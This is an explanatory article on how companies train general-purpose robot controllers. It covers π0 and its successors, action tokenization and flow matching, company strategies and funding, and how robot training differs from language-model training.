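# Physical AGI: how robotics companies train general-purpose robots, and how this differs from training language models

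## What a learned robot controller is

Some robotics companies use the term "physical AGI" for their goal of general intelligence that can do physical work through robots. There is no agreed test for it. These companies train one large neural network to control many kinds of robot on many kinds of task, much as a single language model can translate, summarise and write programs. Typical test tasks include folding laundry and clearing tables. The field takes many of its methods and much of its vocabulary from language-model research, but its models output robot movements instead of text, so training them differs in important ways.

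A robot's controller is a function that turns sensor measurements into motor commands. Roboticists call this function a policy. A learned policy is a neural network, and a training procedure adjusts its numerical weights until its outputs resemble those in a set of examples, so nobody has to write a rule for folding a sleeve.

### One control cycle

*π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a model from the company Physical Intelligence that controls a two-armed robot. Given the instruction "fold the shirt", the robot can fold a T-shirt lying flat on a table in front of it. In a typical two-armed set-up, each arm has six joints, a two-fingered gripper and a camera on the wrist, and a third camera covers the whole table.

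The cycle starts with an observation, which is everything the policy receives at one moment: three colour images, the text of the instruction, and 14 numbers for the positions of the twelve joints and two grippers. Scientific American reported, in an interview with the roboticist Benjie Holson, that the company's robots have no force sensing, so the policy has to tell from the images or the joint angles whether a gripper has caught two layers of cotton instead of one. π0's observation also covers only the present instant, so once the left sleeve is folded in, the only record of that is how the shirt now looks. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, finds that observations limited to the present are still usual.

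From the observation the policy computes actions. One action is a command for every joint and gripper, 14 numbers again, and it covers a fiftieth of a second. π0 outputs 50 of them in one go, a second's worth of motion that researchers call an action chunk. In the usual notation the policy is a conditional probability distribution,

$$\pi(a_1, a_2, \dots, a_{50} \mid o),$$

where $o$ is the current observation and $a_1$ to $a_{50}$ are the actions in the chunk. It has to be a distribution because there are several good ways to fold a shirt. Some people start with the left sleeve and some with the right, and the average of the two sends the gripper to the middle of the chest.

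The computation takes 73 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card, and then the arms move. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), which presents a later model from the same company, describes sending the commands to a simple PD controller, a standard method that drives each joint harder the further it is from its target and damps the motion as it arrives. π0's robot carries out the first 25 actions over half a second without using new camera images, then drops the other 25 and starts over with fresh images. These show the shirt wherever the arms have put it, so each new observation depends on the previous actions, which makes the process a closed loop.

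A rollout is one attempt at a task by a policy running on a robot. In Black and colleagues' shirt-folding test, a rollout could last 15,000 steps (about five minutes), or 600 chunks and 210,000 separate joint and gripper commands. A rollout succeeded if the robot folded both sleeves in and made one half-fold along the length of the shirt. The robot succeeded in nearly all of the ten rollouts, which used five shirts. With so few rollouts, one more failure would lower the success rate by ten percentage points.

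The loop has changed little since then. π0.7 takes images from up to four cameras, along with a few seconds of past frames, and its robots carry out 15 or 25 of the 50 actions in each chunk. Its training simulates delays of up to 240 milliseconds so that the arms can keep moving smoothly while the computer calculates the next chunk.

A policy's output has meaning only for a particular robot body, with its joints, hands and sensors, which roboticists call an embodiment. In *Open X-Embodiment* (2023), O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues trained models on data from several types of arm, using the same seven numbers for each: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. They did not align the coordinate systems, and they warn that identical numbers can produce very different motions on different robots. The body can also affect how a task must be done. Ai and colleagues tried shirt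 folding on a pair of UR5e industrial arms, which were longer and much heavier than the arms used to collect most of their data. The UR5e arms also stood at the sides of the table instead of along one edge, and folding a shirt from there takes a different strategy.

### How the policy learns to fold

To train a policy to fold shirts, people usually first fold many shirts by teleoperation, controlling the robot remotely while a computer records. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes a popular teleoperation system built for under $20,000. The operator moves two small "leader" arms, and two larger "follower" arms copy their joint angles. Fifty times a second, the system stores the camera images and the joint positions of both the followers and the leaders. The leaders' positions serve as the actions because they also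 capture force. When the operator presses on something, the follower stops at the surface while the leader goes a little further, and the gap between them reflects how hard the operator was pressing.

Each recorded moment pairs an observation with what a person did next. Imitation learning trains the policy to reproduce those actions. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, training adjusts the weights to make the human's action as probable as possible given the observation. *RT-1* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2022) expresses this as minimising the negative log-likelihood of the recorded actions, using only successful demonstrations. A policy for a single task needs little data. Zhao and colleagues used 50 demonstrations per task, about ten minutes of recording, to train robots that could slot in a battery or open a small condiment cup in 80 to 90% of attempts. But each policy did only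 one task, and *LeRobot* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026) notes that this method needs retraining whenever the conditions of the experiment change.

Training a general-purpose robot model has two stages, pretraining and post-training, both named after stages of language-model training. Pretraining uses a broad mix of data. π0, for example, trained on roughly 10,000 hours of robot data from seven robot set-ups and 68 tasks, along with public datasets. Post-training uses cleaner demonstrations of one job, from about 5 hours for the simplest jobs to 100 or more for the hardest. Black and colleagues argue that both stages are needed. Expert demonstrations contain few mistakes, so a policy trained on them alone sees few examples of how to recover from one. The messier pretraining data contains many recoveries, but a policy trained only on that data is slow and clumsy at tasks such as folding.

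After pretraining alone, π0 could fold a T-shirt lying flat on a table. For laundry that starts as a crumpled heap in a bin, Black and colleagues added post-training, even though the pretraining data already included that task.

### Programmed robots and language models

A welding arm on a car assembly line uses nearly none of this. An engineer programs the path, fixtures hold every car body in the same place, and the arm repeats the path thousands of times. Where parts vary, classical robotics adds explicit models. One module estimates where the objects are, another uses equations of motion to plan a path, and a third follows it. According to *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021), this kind of planning can solve a problem when the state is observable and the dynamics (how actions change the state) are known.

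Simplified equations mostly don't describe a shirt well enough to plan how to fold it. Cadene and colleagues contrast the factory line with the home, where such equations model contact poorly and each module passes its errors to the next. Zhao and colleagues give the example of opening a condiment cup. To plan the motion, an engineer would have to model how the plastic lid bends as a finger pries at it. A learned policy can be far simpler than that model because it only has to react to where the cup and lid are now. However, an engineer can't read a folding strategy from a policy's several billion weights the way they can read a programmed path before the arm moves.

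A language model also runs in a loop. It takes in text, outputs one token (a word or part of a word), adds the token to the text and runs again. Many robot policies use the same type of network, the transformer. But a language model picks each token from a fixed list, while a robot policy outputs joint angles that can take any value in a range. The 14 values in an action also have to fit together, and for the condiment cup, an error of millimetres means failure. Getting a network built for tokens to produce such values is a separate design problem.

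Every output also has a deadline, because a late motor command acts on a scene that has already changed. A chatbot's answer doesn't become wrong if it arrives two seconds late. Brohan and colleagues write that RT-1 had to run fast and at a consistent speed, which many uses of text and image models don't require. They wanted their robot to be not much slower than a person, which left the model less than 100 milliseconds per action and limited it to 35 million parameters (adjustable weights), a tiny number by the standards of language models. π0 is almost a hundred times larger. It can be this large partly because one computation covers half a second of movement.

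Mistakes affect later inputs for both language models and robot controllers, so the difference is one of degree. A language model's wrong word stays in the text it continues, but that text is exactly the old text plus one token, whereas the robot's next input depends on the physical result of its action. If the gripper picks up two layers of a cotton shirt instead of one, the next image shows a bunched shirt that may look like nothing in the demonstrations, which makes another error more likely.

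A robot also can't undo some of its actions. A person can delete a language model's bad paragraph before anyone reads it, though software agents that can send email or delete files share some of the robot's problem. A robot that folds a shirt badly can shake it out and start again, but Ai and colleagues also had π0.7 slice a zucchini and peel carrots, where it can't reverse a bad cut.

### Moravec's paradox

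By 2025, language models could solve olympiad mathematics problems, but no robot had comparable ability. The standard explanation is Moravec's paradox. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it is comparatively easy to make computers play checkers or pass intelligence tests at an adult level, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. He argued that seeing and moving are hard but feel easy to humans because those abilities evolved over a very long time, while abstract thought is recent. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) attributes the gap to missing data. Language models learn from what people write down, and nobody writes down how to move an arm while scrubbing a greasy pan, because everyone can already do it and no one can put it into words. The company tested this idea on everyday tasks proposed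 by Holson, such as using a key and making a peanut butter sandwich. Its pretrained robot model, after further training on under nine hours of data for most tasks, succeeded in 52% of attempts on average. A standard vision-language model (a network trained on images and text) that got the further training but not the robot pretraining completed none of the tasks.

That result supports the explanation from data but is not evidence for or against the one from evolution. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that nobody has ever tested the paradox, and that it looks true because researchers ignore the many tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both. Computer vision was a favourite example until deep learning made rapid progress on it around 2012. Narayanan seems right that the paradox is a poor guide to what machines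 will be able to do next. Holson chose the challenge tasks to be too hard for robots with cameras, simple grippers and no sense of touch, but almost all of them were done within three months, and Holson admitted to having "wildly underestimated" such machines. The data version holds up better as an explanation of why text alone did not produce capable robots.

### From RT-1 to the first company models

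According to O'Neill and colleagues, until the early 2020s researchers usually trained a separate model for each application, robot and even environment. A policy trained to open drawers in one laboratory was of little use in another.

In December 2022 Google published RT-1, a single policy that could follow more than 700 instructions, such as to pick up a can or open a drawer. Google trained it on 130,000 demonstrations, collected with 13 robots over 17 months. RT-1 had a 97% success rate on the instructions it was trained on, and it produced three actions a second.

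RT-2 followed in July 2023. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) describes taking vision-language models already trained on web data and training them further on a mixture of web data and RT-1's demonstrations, with the robot's actions written as text tokens. The paper called the result a vision-language-action model, or VLA, a name that is still used. The model could apply knowledge from the web to robot tasks. For example, when asked for an improvised hammer, it selected a rock. However, the paper reports that the model's physical skills stayed within those in the robot data. The largest version had 55 billion parameters and ran on a cloud service that the robot queried over the network. It produced only one to three actions a second, which is too slow for tasks like folding a shirt.

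Open X-Embodiment, published in October 2023, pooled 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories to train models across different robots. The combined dataset held over a million recorded trajectories from 22 types of robot. Models trained on data from several robots could outperform models trained on one robot's data alone.

π0 came out in October 2024 and put these pieces together: a pretrained vision-language model, data from many robots, and action chunks fast enough for cloth. Seven of RT-1's authors are also authors of π0, so the continuity is partly one of people. Black and colleagues call it a robot foundation model, meaning one large model that trains on many tasks, and often many embodiments, before someone adapts or prompts it for a given job. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics and NVIDIA's GR00T N1, a model for humanoid robots, both followed in March 2025.

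## What the companies aim to build

The companies that train these models describe their goals in similar words, but their goals differ. Physical Intelligence wants "a model that will control any robot to do any task". Skild AI, a Pittsburgh start-up, wants "any task, any hardware, one brain", as its president Abhinav Gupta put it in The Next Web's *The “GPT moment” for robots is already here* (2026). *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* gives the start-up Generalist's mission as building "physical AGI" and making it useful to everyone.

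### Different targets

Physical Intelligence and Skild define their goals by the range of tasks and robot bodies a model can handle, without limiting how much new data each task may need. Generalist puts more weight on speed. It wants people to be able to walk up to a robot and get it to do any task almost immediately. A model that needs 100 hours of demonstrations for each hard task, as π0 did, could eventually meet the first two companies' goals but not Generalist's. Skild is also moving toward faster learning, since Gupta hopes for a model that needs at most one example of a new task.

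*Project Go-Big*, from the Californian humanoid robot maker Figure, describes a path to "human-level intelligence in the home". This goal is narrower in that one type of robot would be enough to achieve it.

A shared test of success would have to specify which tasks and robots count, how much training each new task allows, how often the robot must succeed and how much people may help it. Nobody has agreed on any of these, and some of them conflict. Carolina Parada, the head of robotics at Google DeepMind, says developers have to choose between maximum accuracy in specific situations and a broad range of tasks, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*. Gupta uses a commercial marker of success, expecting robotics to have its "GPT moment" as robots become common in factories and warehouses, then in public spaces, then in homes. Thousands of robots that each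 do one job would meet that standard without any of them being general. Generalist leaves the endpoint open, and its goal is to build whatever is needed to make physical AGI real, without being tied to one method or label, according to Robotics 24/7's *Generalist raises $400M to scale physical AI* (2026).

### Selling a model for other companies' robots

Physical Intelligence, Skild, Generalist and another start-up, FieldAI, develop models for robots that other companies make. Physical Intelligence (2026) argues for this approach by comparing robotics with software. A developer whose app needs to understand language can send requests to an existing language model, but one who wants a robot to pack boxes has to write controllers, build data pipelines and train a model. Some of those steps are still open research problems.

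Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) argues that construction, surgery and warehouse automation each need an entire company, and that none of those companies could also solve physical intelligence from scratch. Its answer is the Pi API, which the company opened to outside developers on 13 October 2026. Developers upload recordings from their own robots, post-train a model on the company's computers and then run it over the internet. Partners include Actor, whose driverless wheel loader fills a dump truck in Utah. Another user, Almond, took four days with the API to get its two-armed robot to smooth the rough edges of parts used in the robot's own assembly.

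Developers can usually start building on a language model by typing a request, but Pi API users still have to collect demonstrations, train the model, test it on the robot and use the failures to decide what to record next. They also depend on a network connection while the robot is moving, and some early users had connection problems.

Skild's argument is mainly about data. Gupta says that no single task or type of robot produces enough data to train a robust model, so a company should pool data from everywhere and train one model on it. Each robot a customer deploys then adds more. Skild's software runs on assembly lines at Nvidia's factory in Houston, and the robot makers ABB Robotics, Universal Robots and Mobile Industrial Robots are building it into their own machines. Popa (2026) reports in *Skild AI hit $100M in run-rate revenue* that Skild's newest model, S1, came out in August 2026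 and learns a task from one video of a person doing it.

Some evidence supports this loop. Weave, a start-up whose robots fold laundry in San Francisco, uses Physical Intelligence's models. When Physical Intelligence added Weave's recordings to pretraining, remote workers had to step in half as often. But that was on Weave's own robots and task. Pooling data gives a model seller a lasting advantage only if one customer's data also helps other customers, who have different robots and jobs.

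Generalist's newest model, GEN-1.5, also dates from August 2026 and can attempt some short tasks after a single demonstration. FieldAI covers a wider range of machines. It wants to build one general-purpose brain for humanoids, robot dogs, drones and industrial rovers, and sells to construction firms, data-centre operators and defence companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *Robot software startup FieldAI is set to raise $700M*).

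### Building the robot and the model together

A company that sells only a model has to work with whatever sensors its customers' robots have. Physical Intelligence's policies, for example, had to work without force sensing. Figure builds its own robots, so it could change the hand. *Introducing Helix 02* describes a model that uses cameras in the robot's palms and touch sensors in its fingertips, both new on Figure 03, the company's third humanoid. The palm cameras help when the robot reaches into a cupboard and its arm blocks the view from its head.

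Genesis AI, which has offices in Europe and California, develops its AI, hardware and training systems together to shorten its test cycles, according to CNA's *French robot maker Genesis raises $500 million at $3.5 billion valuation*. Its robot, Eno, has a folding body on wheels and no head. Genesis is testing a few with customers and expects a wider rollout in 2027.

Companies can use the robots they build to collect training data before selling any. Tesla announced on 21 October 2026 that it had started making its Optimus humanoid on a production line in Fremont, California. Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus el mismo día* (2026) reports that the first robots go to an internal programme called Optimus Academy, where they gather training data before doing any productive work. Tesla plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practising there, according to *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*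 (易, 2026). Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, expects deliveries to other companies only around the end of 2027 and says that the robot's AI, mechanical reliability and lifespan all still need work. He is aiming for production of 20,000 robots a week by then, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026). Tesla has not published how many it has made so far.

1X collects its training data in customers' homes. Its humanoid, NEO, costs $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that NEO does only basic chores by itself. For anything else, the owner can book a session in which a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset controls the robot. 1X uses the recording to help train its model. The company wants data from homes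 because the objects and their positions differ from one home to the next and keep changing. Owners can refuse to share their data.

Figure is developing robots for both homes and factories. It introduced its newest model, Helix 2.5, on 17 September 2026, along with tests in which robots completed 56% of trials across 30 homes that were new to them. At a BMW plant in South Carolina, its Figure 03 robot is learning to take jumbled parts and place them on carts in the order the assembly line needs. BMW announced that project in June 2026, according to Genbeta's *Brett Adcock, CEO de Figure AI y joven gurú de la IA*. The London company Humanoid has developed wheeled and walking robots, as well as software to coordinate them. The parts maker Schaeffler has placed a binding order for 1,000 to 2,000 of its wheeled robots by 2032, according to SiliconANGLE's *Humanoid raises $152M at $1.35B valuation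 to bring human-like robots into factories* (2026).

Chinese manufacturers compete on price. Unitree sells its G1 humanoid from about $16,000 and has shipped thousands of robots, according to La Opinión's *Del prototipo a la fábrica*. In its stock-market filing, Unitree lists Tesla as a direct competitor because of Tesla's experience with mass production. The carmaker XPENG is also developing a humanoid.

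If a company builds everything itself, a mechanical problem can delay the whole product. Tesla's engineers have mostly settled the design of Optimus except for its hands, which need custom gears and have to survive long use. Gupta doesn't think humanoid hardware is ready for deployment yet, but Skild can put its software on forklifts and robotic arms in the meantime.

### Robotics inside a language-model lab

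Google DeepMind also wants to supply models for other companies' robots. *Gemini Robotics* calls its models "the intelligence layer to power any kind of robot". Google differs in already having a leading general-purpose model, Gemini, to build on. It released Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026, and Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable vision-language-action model. One part of the system reads the instruction and the camera video and plans what to do, and another generates the movements. To train the system, Google used its Gemini 4 Argon model to create thousands of simulations from real camera data.

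Only partners such as Apptronik, Agile Robots and Boston Dynamics have access to the system so far. Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids have used it to assemble components at several Mercedes-Benz factories in Europe. The system runs in the cloud, so commands arrive with a delay, a problem some Pi API users also had.

OpenAI has returned to robotics after giving it up. In 2019 its robotic hand, Dactyl, solved a Rubik's cube after training in simulation. The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots* reports that OpenAI ended that programme in 2020 because it thought it could reach general AI faster without robots and because robot training data was too scarce. OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, who led the work, confirmed the closure in 2021. The company has been rebuilding the team since January 2025, and the new programme grew out of its research on simulating the world.

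Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, invited engineers to join in a post on 31 May 2026, quoted in LatestLY's *OpenAI Robotics Hiring Engineers To Manufacture Robots* (2026). By September, OpenAI had 27 open robotics jobs, up from 11 in May, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Will Pay You a $500,000 Salary Plus Equity*. One was for a manager of data-collection facilities. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI 重新造机器人* (2026) points to others in gear design, motors and supply chains, and concludes that OpenAI wants to improve the body and the model together and to produce itself the data it lacked in its first attempt at robotics. This approach would combine Google's starting point with Figure's strategy.

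Altman has said that OpenAI will "definitely do a humanoid", along with other designs, and that data centres are a likely first place to use them. The long-term aim is a personal robot for everyone. *OpenAI is building a humanoid robot* (Parvez, 2026) reports that Altman considers the robot's "brain" a harder problem than its body, whereas Tesla's engineers are stuck on the hand.

### Money and customers

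Investors have put large sums into all three strategies. Robotics and physical AI companies raised $33.4 billion in the first half of 2026, more than the $28.7 billion they raised in all of 2025, according to PitchBook data in Head Topics' *ロボット・フィジカルAI企業の資金調達*. Those totals cover much more than general-purpose robot models. For example, the defence company Anduril raised $5 billion of the 2026 total.

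Physical Intelligence is in talks to nearly double its valuation, although it has no revenue yet, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026). Figure's valuation, reported in Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*, is higher but more than a year old.

| Company | Funding and valuation | Revenue and customers | Source |
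|---|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence | In talks for at least $1bn at about $20bn (October 2026) | No revenue | Dina |
| Skild AI | $1.4bn at $14bn (January 2026) | $100M annual run-rate, more than 60 companies (September 2026) | Popa |
| Generalist | $400M (June 2026) | — | Robotics 24/7 |
| FieldAI | $700M at $10bn, signed but not closed (October 2026) | $135M in revenue and contracts combined, more than 30 customers | Stanciuc |
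| Figure | Over $1bn at $39bn (September 2025) | — | Centrum.cz |
| Genesis AI | $500M at $3.5bn (November 2026) | Tests with a few customers | CNA |

The revenue figures measure different things. Skild's $100 million is a run-rate, which scales recent recurring revenue up to a year, so the company has not necessarily earned that much in any twelve months. Its 2025 revenue was about $30 million. FieldAI's figure is a looser measure than Skild's because it includes contracted revenue the company has not yet earned.

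Skild's run-rate is also large for the size of its fleet. The company says its software runs on hundreds of robots. If that means fewer than a thousand, the run-rate is more than $100,000 per robot per year. That seems high for software alone, so some of the money probably pays for engineering work or for robots that are not running yet. Still, the number of companies using Skild rose from eight to more than 60 during 2026, which is better evidence of demand than a valuation.

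Physical Intelligence has no revenue, but its partner Ultra runs its models on robots that pack orders for paying warehouse customers. Physical Intelligence's investors include OpenAI and CapitalG, the growth fund of Google's parent company, so both language-model labs discussed here have a link to a competitor.

### How the agendas differ from those of language-model labs

Leading language-model labs put much of their effort into automating AI research and building software agents, which carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI announced a shift towards agent apps shortly before Altman called for robot engineers. Robotics companies put more of their effort into collecting data, making robot hands more dexterous and getting robots into workplaces. Figure, for instance, has a data partnership with the property company Brookfield, which owns over 100,000 homes.

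The difference comes largely from how each kind of system gets experience. A lab can start thousands of copies of a software agent on computers it already has, and a program can check many of the results. Gupta points out that companies have to deploy robots one by one, which slows growth. Deployment is therefore part of a robotics company's research, and Gupta expects the company with the most robots in use to get the best data.

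The agendas partly overlap. Google used Gemini 4 Argon to build simulations, so progress in language models directly helped to train robots. If automated research produces better training methods, robotics companies should benefit too. But each time a real robot practices a task such as folding a towel, it still needs the time to physically do it, so how much robotics speeds up would depend a lot on how far simulation can replace real practice.

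### Whether general intelligence needs a body

Some researchers think robots are necessary for general intelligence, regardless of their practical uses. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1990 that an intelligent system's representations have to be grounded in the physical world. Gupta argues more narrowly that skill requires practice, since nobody learns to play like Roger Federer just by watching videos of him. Generalist adds that it is far easier to show exactly how to press two Lego bricks together than to describe it.

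Alan Turing, by contrast, argued in 1950 that a learning machine does not need legs or eyes. He cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind but could be educated because she and her teacher could communicate in both directions. OpenAI closed its first robotics team because it thought robots were a slower route to general AI. This is a weaker, more practical claim than Turing's, since robots could still turn out to be necessary. The progress of language models since then makes OpenAI's decision look like a good one.

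OpenAI now describes general-purpose robots as a way to make progress towards general AI. It may have changed its mind about whether general AI needs a body, or it may just think that getting enough data to train robots has become a solvable problem. The Decoder says it is unclear what the company hopes to gain, and suggests that the real purpose could be to collect training data.

The evidence so far suggests that reasoning about the physical world and acting in it are separate abilities. RT-2's choice of a rock as a hammer suggests that a model can learn some physical common sense without a body. However, 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6, which did well at coarse robot tasks, succeeded only 10% of the time at a puzzle that required precise contact and force control. If "general intelligence" includes physical work, training on text and images alone has not been enough to produce it.

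Even then, the experience may not have to come from the robot's own body. People can record demonstrations for GEN-1.5 with a pair of handheld grippers, and Figure says its robots learned to navigate cluttered rooms from video filmed from people's point of view. Brooks's stronger claim would need different evidence, such as a model that gets better at mathematics or planning because it also trained on a robot. OpenAI's plan to use robots in data centres makes commercial sense whether or not robot training ever improves a model in this way.

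## How a vision-language model is made to output movements

A vision-language model is a useful starting point for a robot policy because it can already tell a spoon from a fork and connect either one to an instruction. But it outputs tokens, while a robot arm needs precise numbers. The first vision-language-action models represented those numbers as tokens. Many newer ones add a smaller network that generates the numbers directly using a method called flow matching, which Kadam and Parsa describe as the current default in frontier systems.

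### Actions as tokens

RT-2 and OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, make action tokens in the same way. Both rescale the range that each joint covers in the training data to run from −1 to 1, then divide it into 256 equal bins. A joint value of 0.3 falls into the 167th bin. Each bin gets its own token, usually replacing a rarely used entry in the model's vocabulary. The network needs no new parts. It trains like any language model, by raising the probability of the correct next token, and a few lines of software turn its tokens back into joint values.

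Binning limits precision. If a shoulder joint has a range of 180 degrees, each bin is 0.7 degrees wide, so neighbouring bins are about 7 millimetres apart at the end of a 60-centimetre arm. Binning also produces a lot of tokens. An arm with six joints and a gripper needs 7 values per action, so at 50 actions a second, one second of motion takes 350 tokens, or 700 for two arms. The model generates these tokens one at a time, and each requires a pass through the whole network.

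Training also breaks down at high sampling rates, so a faster computer would not have been enough. In *FAST*, Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer to draw a smooth curve through four given points, changing only the number of values sampled from the curve, from 25 to 800. Binning worked well with few samples, but as the number grew, the error rose steeply until the model just repeated the first value. When samples lie close together, each token is nearly always the same as the one before, so copying is almost always right and the model gets little training signal to learn anything else. On real robots, policies with binned actions likewise made no progress at clearing a table at 20 actions a second or folding a T-shirt at 50.

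Their solution, also called FAST, compresses the movement before the model has to predict it. It uses the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG files use to compress photographs. For one joint with positions $a_0, \dots, a_{49}$ over a second, the transform computes

$$C_k = \sum_{n=0}^{49} a_n \cos\!\left[\frac{\pi}{50}\left(n+\tfrac{1}{2}\right)k\right].$$

$C_0$ is proportional to the joint's average position, $C_1$ measures one slow sweep from one side to the other, and the later coefficients measure faster and faster shaking. Arms mostly move smoothly, so the later coefficients are close to zero. FAST multiplies every coefficient by 10 and rounds it to a whole number, which turns most of them into exact zeros. It then merges runs of zeros and other common combinations into single tokens using byte-pair encoding, the procedure that builds many language models' vocabularies. The slow components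 come first in the sequence, so the model predicts the overall shape of a movement before its details.

For the two-armed shirt-folding data, FAST cut the number of tokens per second from 700 to 53. Across the datasets Pertsch and colleagues tested, it used roughly 30 tokens per arm for each second of motion, whether the robot ran at 5 or 50 actions a second. This suggests that the number of tokens depends on how complicated the movement is, not on how often it is sampled. A version of π0 that used these tokens matched the original's performance with a fifth of the computing time in training. But it took about 750 milliseconds to generate one second of motion, while the original took about 100 on the same type of graphics card.

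*FASTer* (2025) replaces the cosine transform with a learned compressor and generates tokens in blocks to save time. Unlike words, movements have a physical order. If the right answer is bin 167, standard training treats bin 168 as no better than bin 3, although bin 168 would put the arm in almost the right place. *ActionPiece* (2026) trains its tokens to preserve this order.

### Why predicting the average fails

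The simplest way to avoid tokens is to have the network output the joint values themselves, and train it to minimise the squared distance from the demonstrated action. Suppose an obstacle stands in front of the gripper. Half of the demonstrations pass it on the left, at −1, and half on the right, at +1. If the network outputs a value $c$, its expected error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(c+1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(c-1)^2 = c^2 + 1,$$

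which is smallest at $c = 0$, where the gripper hits the obstacle. Using the absolute distance doesn't help much. The expected error is then 1 for every $c$ between −1 and 1, so training gives no reason to prefer either safe side to a collision. A model that outputs tokens avoids this problem, since it can give each of the two good bins a probability of 50% and then pick one.

In *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) saw a related failure in simulated tasks such as throwing and catching. Averaging several predictions for the same moment gave poor results even with no computation delay.

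This matters less when the demonstrations agree, because if they all go left, the average also goes left. OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA that outputs joint values directly, scored 97.1% on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, compared with 76.5% for the original, but it also added action chunks and generated all the values in parallel. Kadam and Parsa consider direct prediction well suited to fine-tuning on a narrow task. On a real table-clearing task, however, Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* that their version of direct prediction performed worst overall among the designs they compared.

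### Flow matching

Flow matching can represent several good actions without using tokens. It trains a network to turn random noise into a valid action step by step, and it is related to the diffusion methods used in image generators.

For each training example, the procedure takes a demonstrated action $a$, draws random noise $\varepsilon$ from a normal distribution, and picks a time $t$ between 0 and 1. This time has nothing to do with the robot's clock. It only says how far the noise has travelled towards the action. The procedure then mixes the two:

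$$x_t = t\,a + (1-t)\,\varepsilon.$$

At $t=0$ this is pure noise and at $t=1$ it is the action. In between, $x_t$ moves along a straight line at a constant velocity, $a - \varepsilon$. The network $v_\theta$ receives the mixture, the time and the robot's observation $o$, and training adjusts its weights $\theta$ to predict that velocity:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert v_\theta(x_t, t, o) - (a - \varepsilon)\big\rVert^2.$$

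(The π0 paper prints the target with the opposite sign, which contradicts its own rule for generating actions. Later code from the same company has it as above.)

On the robot there is no demonstrated action to mix in. The policy starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted velocity, in π0's case for ten steps:

$$x_{t+0.1} = x_t + 0.1\,v_\theta(x_t, t, o).$$

If the noise for one joint is −0.5 and the demonstrated action is 0.3, the velocity is 0.3 − (−0.5) = 0.8, and the mixture halfway between them is −0.1. If the network predicts this velocity correctly on the robot, each of ten steps adds 0.08, taking the value from −0.5 to −0.42, then −0.34, and eventually 0.3. In practice, $a$ is a whole action chunk. For a two-armed robot, that is 50 actions of 14 values each, so each step updates all 700 numbers.

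If the path is a straight line, ten steps may seem unnecessary. They are needed because the same noisy value can lie on the way to different actions. In the obstacle example, a perfectly trained network would predict

$$v(x,t) = \frac{\tanh\!\big(t x/(1-t)^2\big) - x}{1-t},$$

where the tanh term is the average of −1 and +1, weighted by how likely each one is given the current value $x$. Suppose the noise starts at 0.4. At first it carries no information about which side to take, so the weighted average is 0 and the value drifts towards the middle, reaching 0.28 after four steps. By then a value of 0.28 is more likely to be on its way to +1 than to −1. The velocity changes direction, and the tenth step ends at 1.0, safely to the right. Noise of −0.4 ends at −1.0. A single large step from the start would have landed on 0, in the obstacle.

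The choice between actions therefore begins in the early, noisy part of the path, which π0's training samples more often. Black and colleagues give another reason for sampling this part more. Many different pictures can fit a caption given to an image generator, but a robot's camera images narrow down the right action much more, so even finding the average action is hard.

The table compares the speed of the methods. OpenVLA, π0-FAST and π0 ran on the same type of consumer graphics card, while RT-2 and OpenVLA-OFT used data-centre hardware.

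| Model | How it outputs actions | Parameters | Reported speed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-2 | Binned tokens | 55 billion | 1–3 actions a second | Kadam and Parsa |
| OpenVLA | Binned tokens | 7 billion | About 6 actions a second | Kadam and Parsa |
| π0-FAST | Compressed tokens | About 3 billion | 750 ms per second of motion | Pertsch and colleagues |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Direct prediction | 7 billion | 110 ms per chunk | Kadam and Parsa |
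| π0 | Flow matching | 3.3 billion | 73 ms per second of motion | Black and colleagues |

### Inside π0.7

Physical Intelligence's π0.7 has two main parts. The larger is the backbone, a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model that starts from Google's open Gemma 3. About 400 million of those parameters form a vision encoder, which turns camera images into tokens. The backbone also receives the robot's joint positions and a text prompt, which can contain more than the instruction. The smaller part is the action expert, an 860-million-parameter network that does the flow matching.

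The action expert gets information from the backbone through attention, the transformer operation that lets the computation for one token use information from others. The action expert has 50 tokens, one for each action in the chunk. Each token can use information from the other 49 and everything the backbone has computed about the scene and the instruction.

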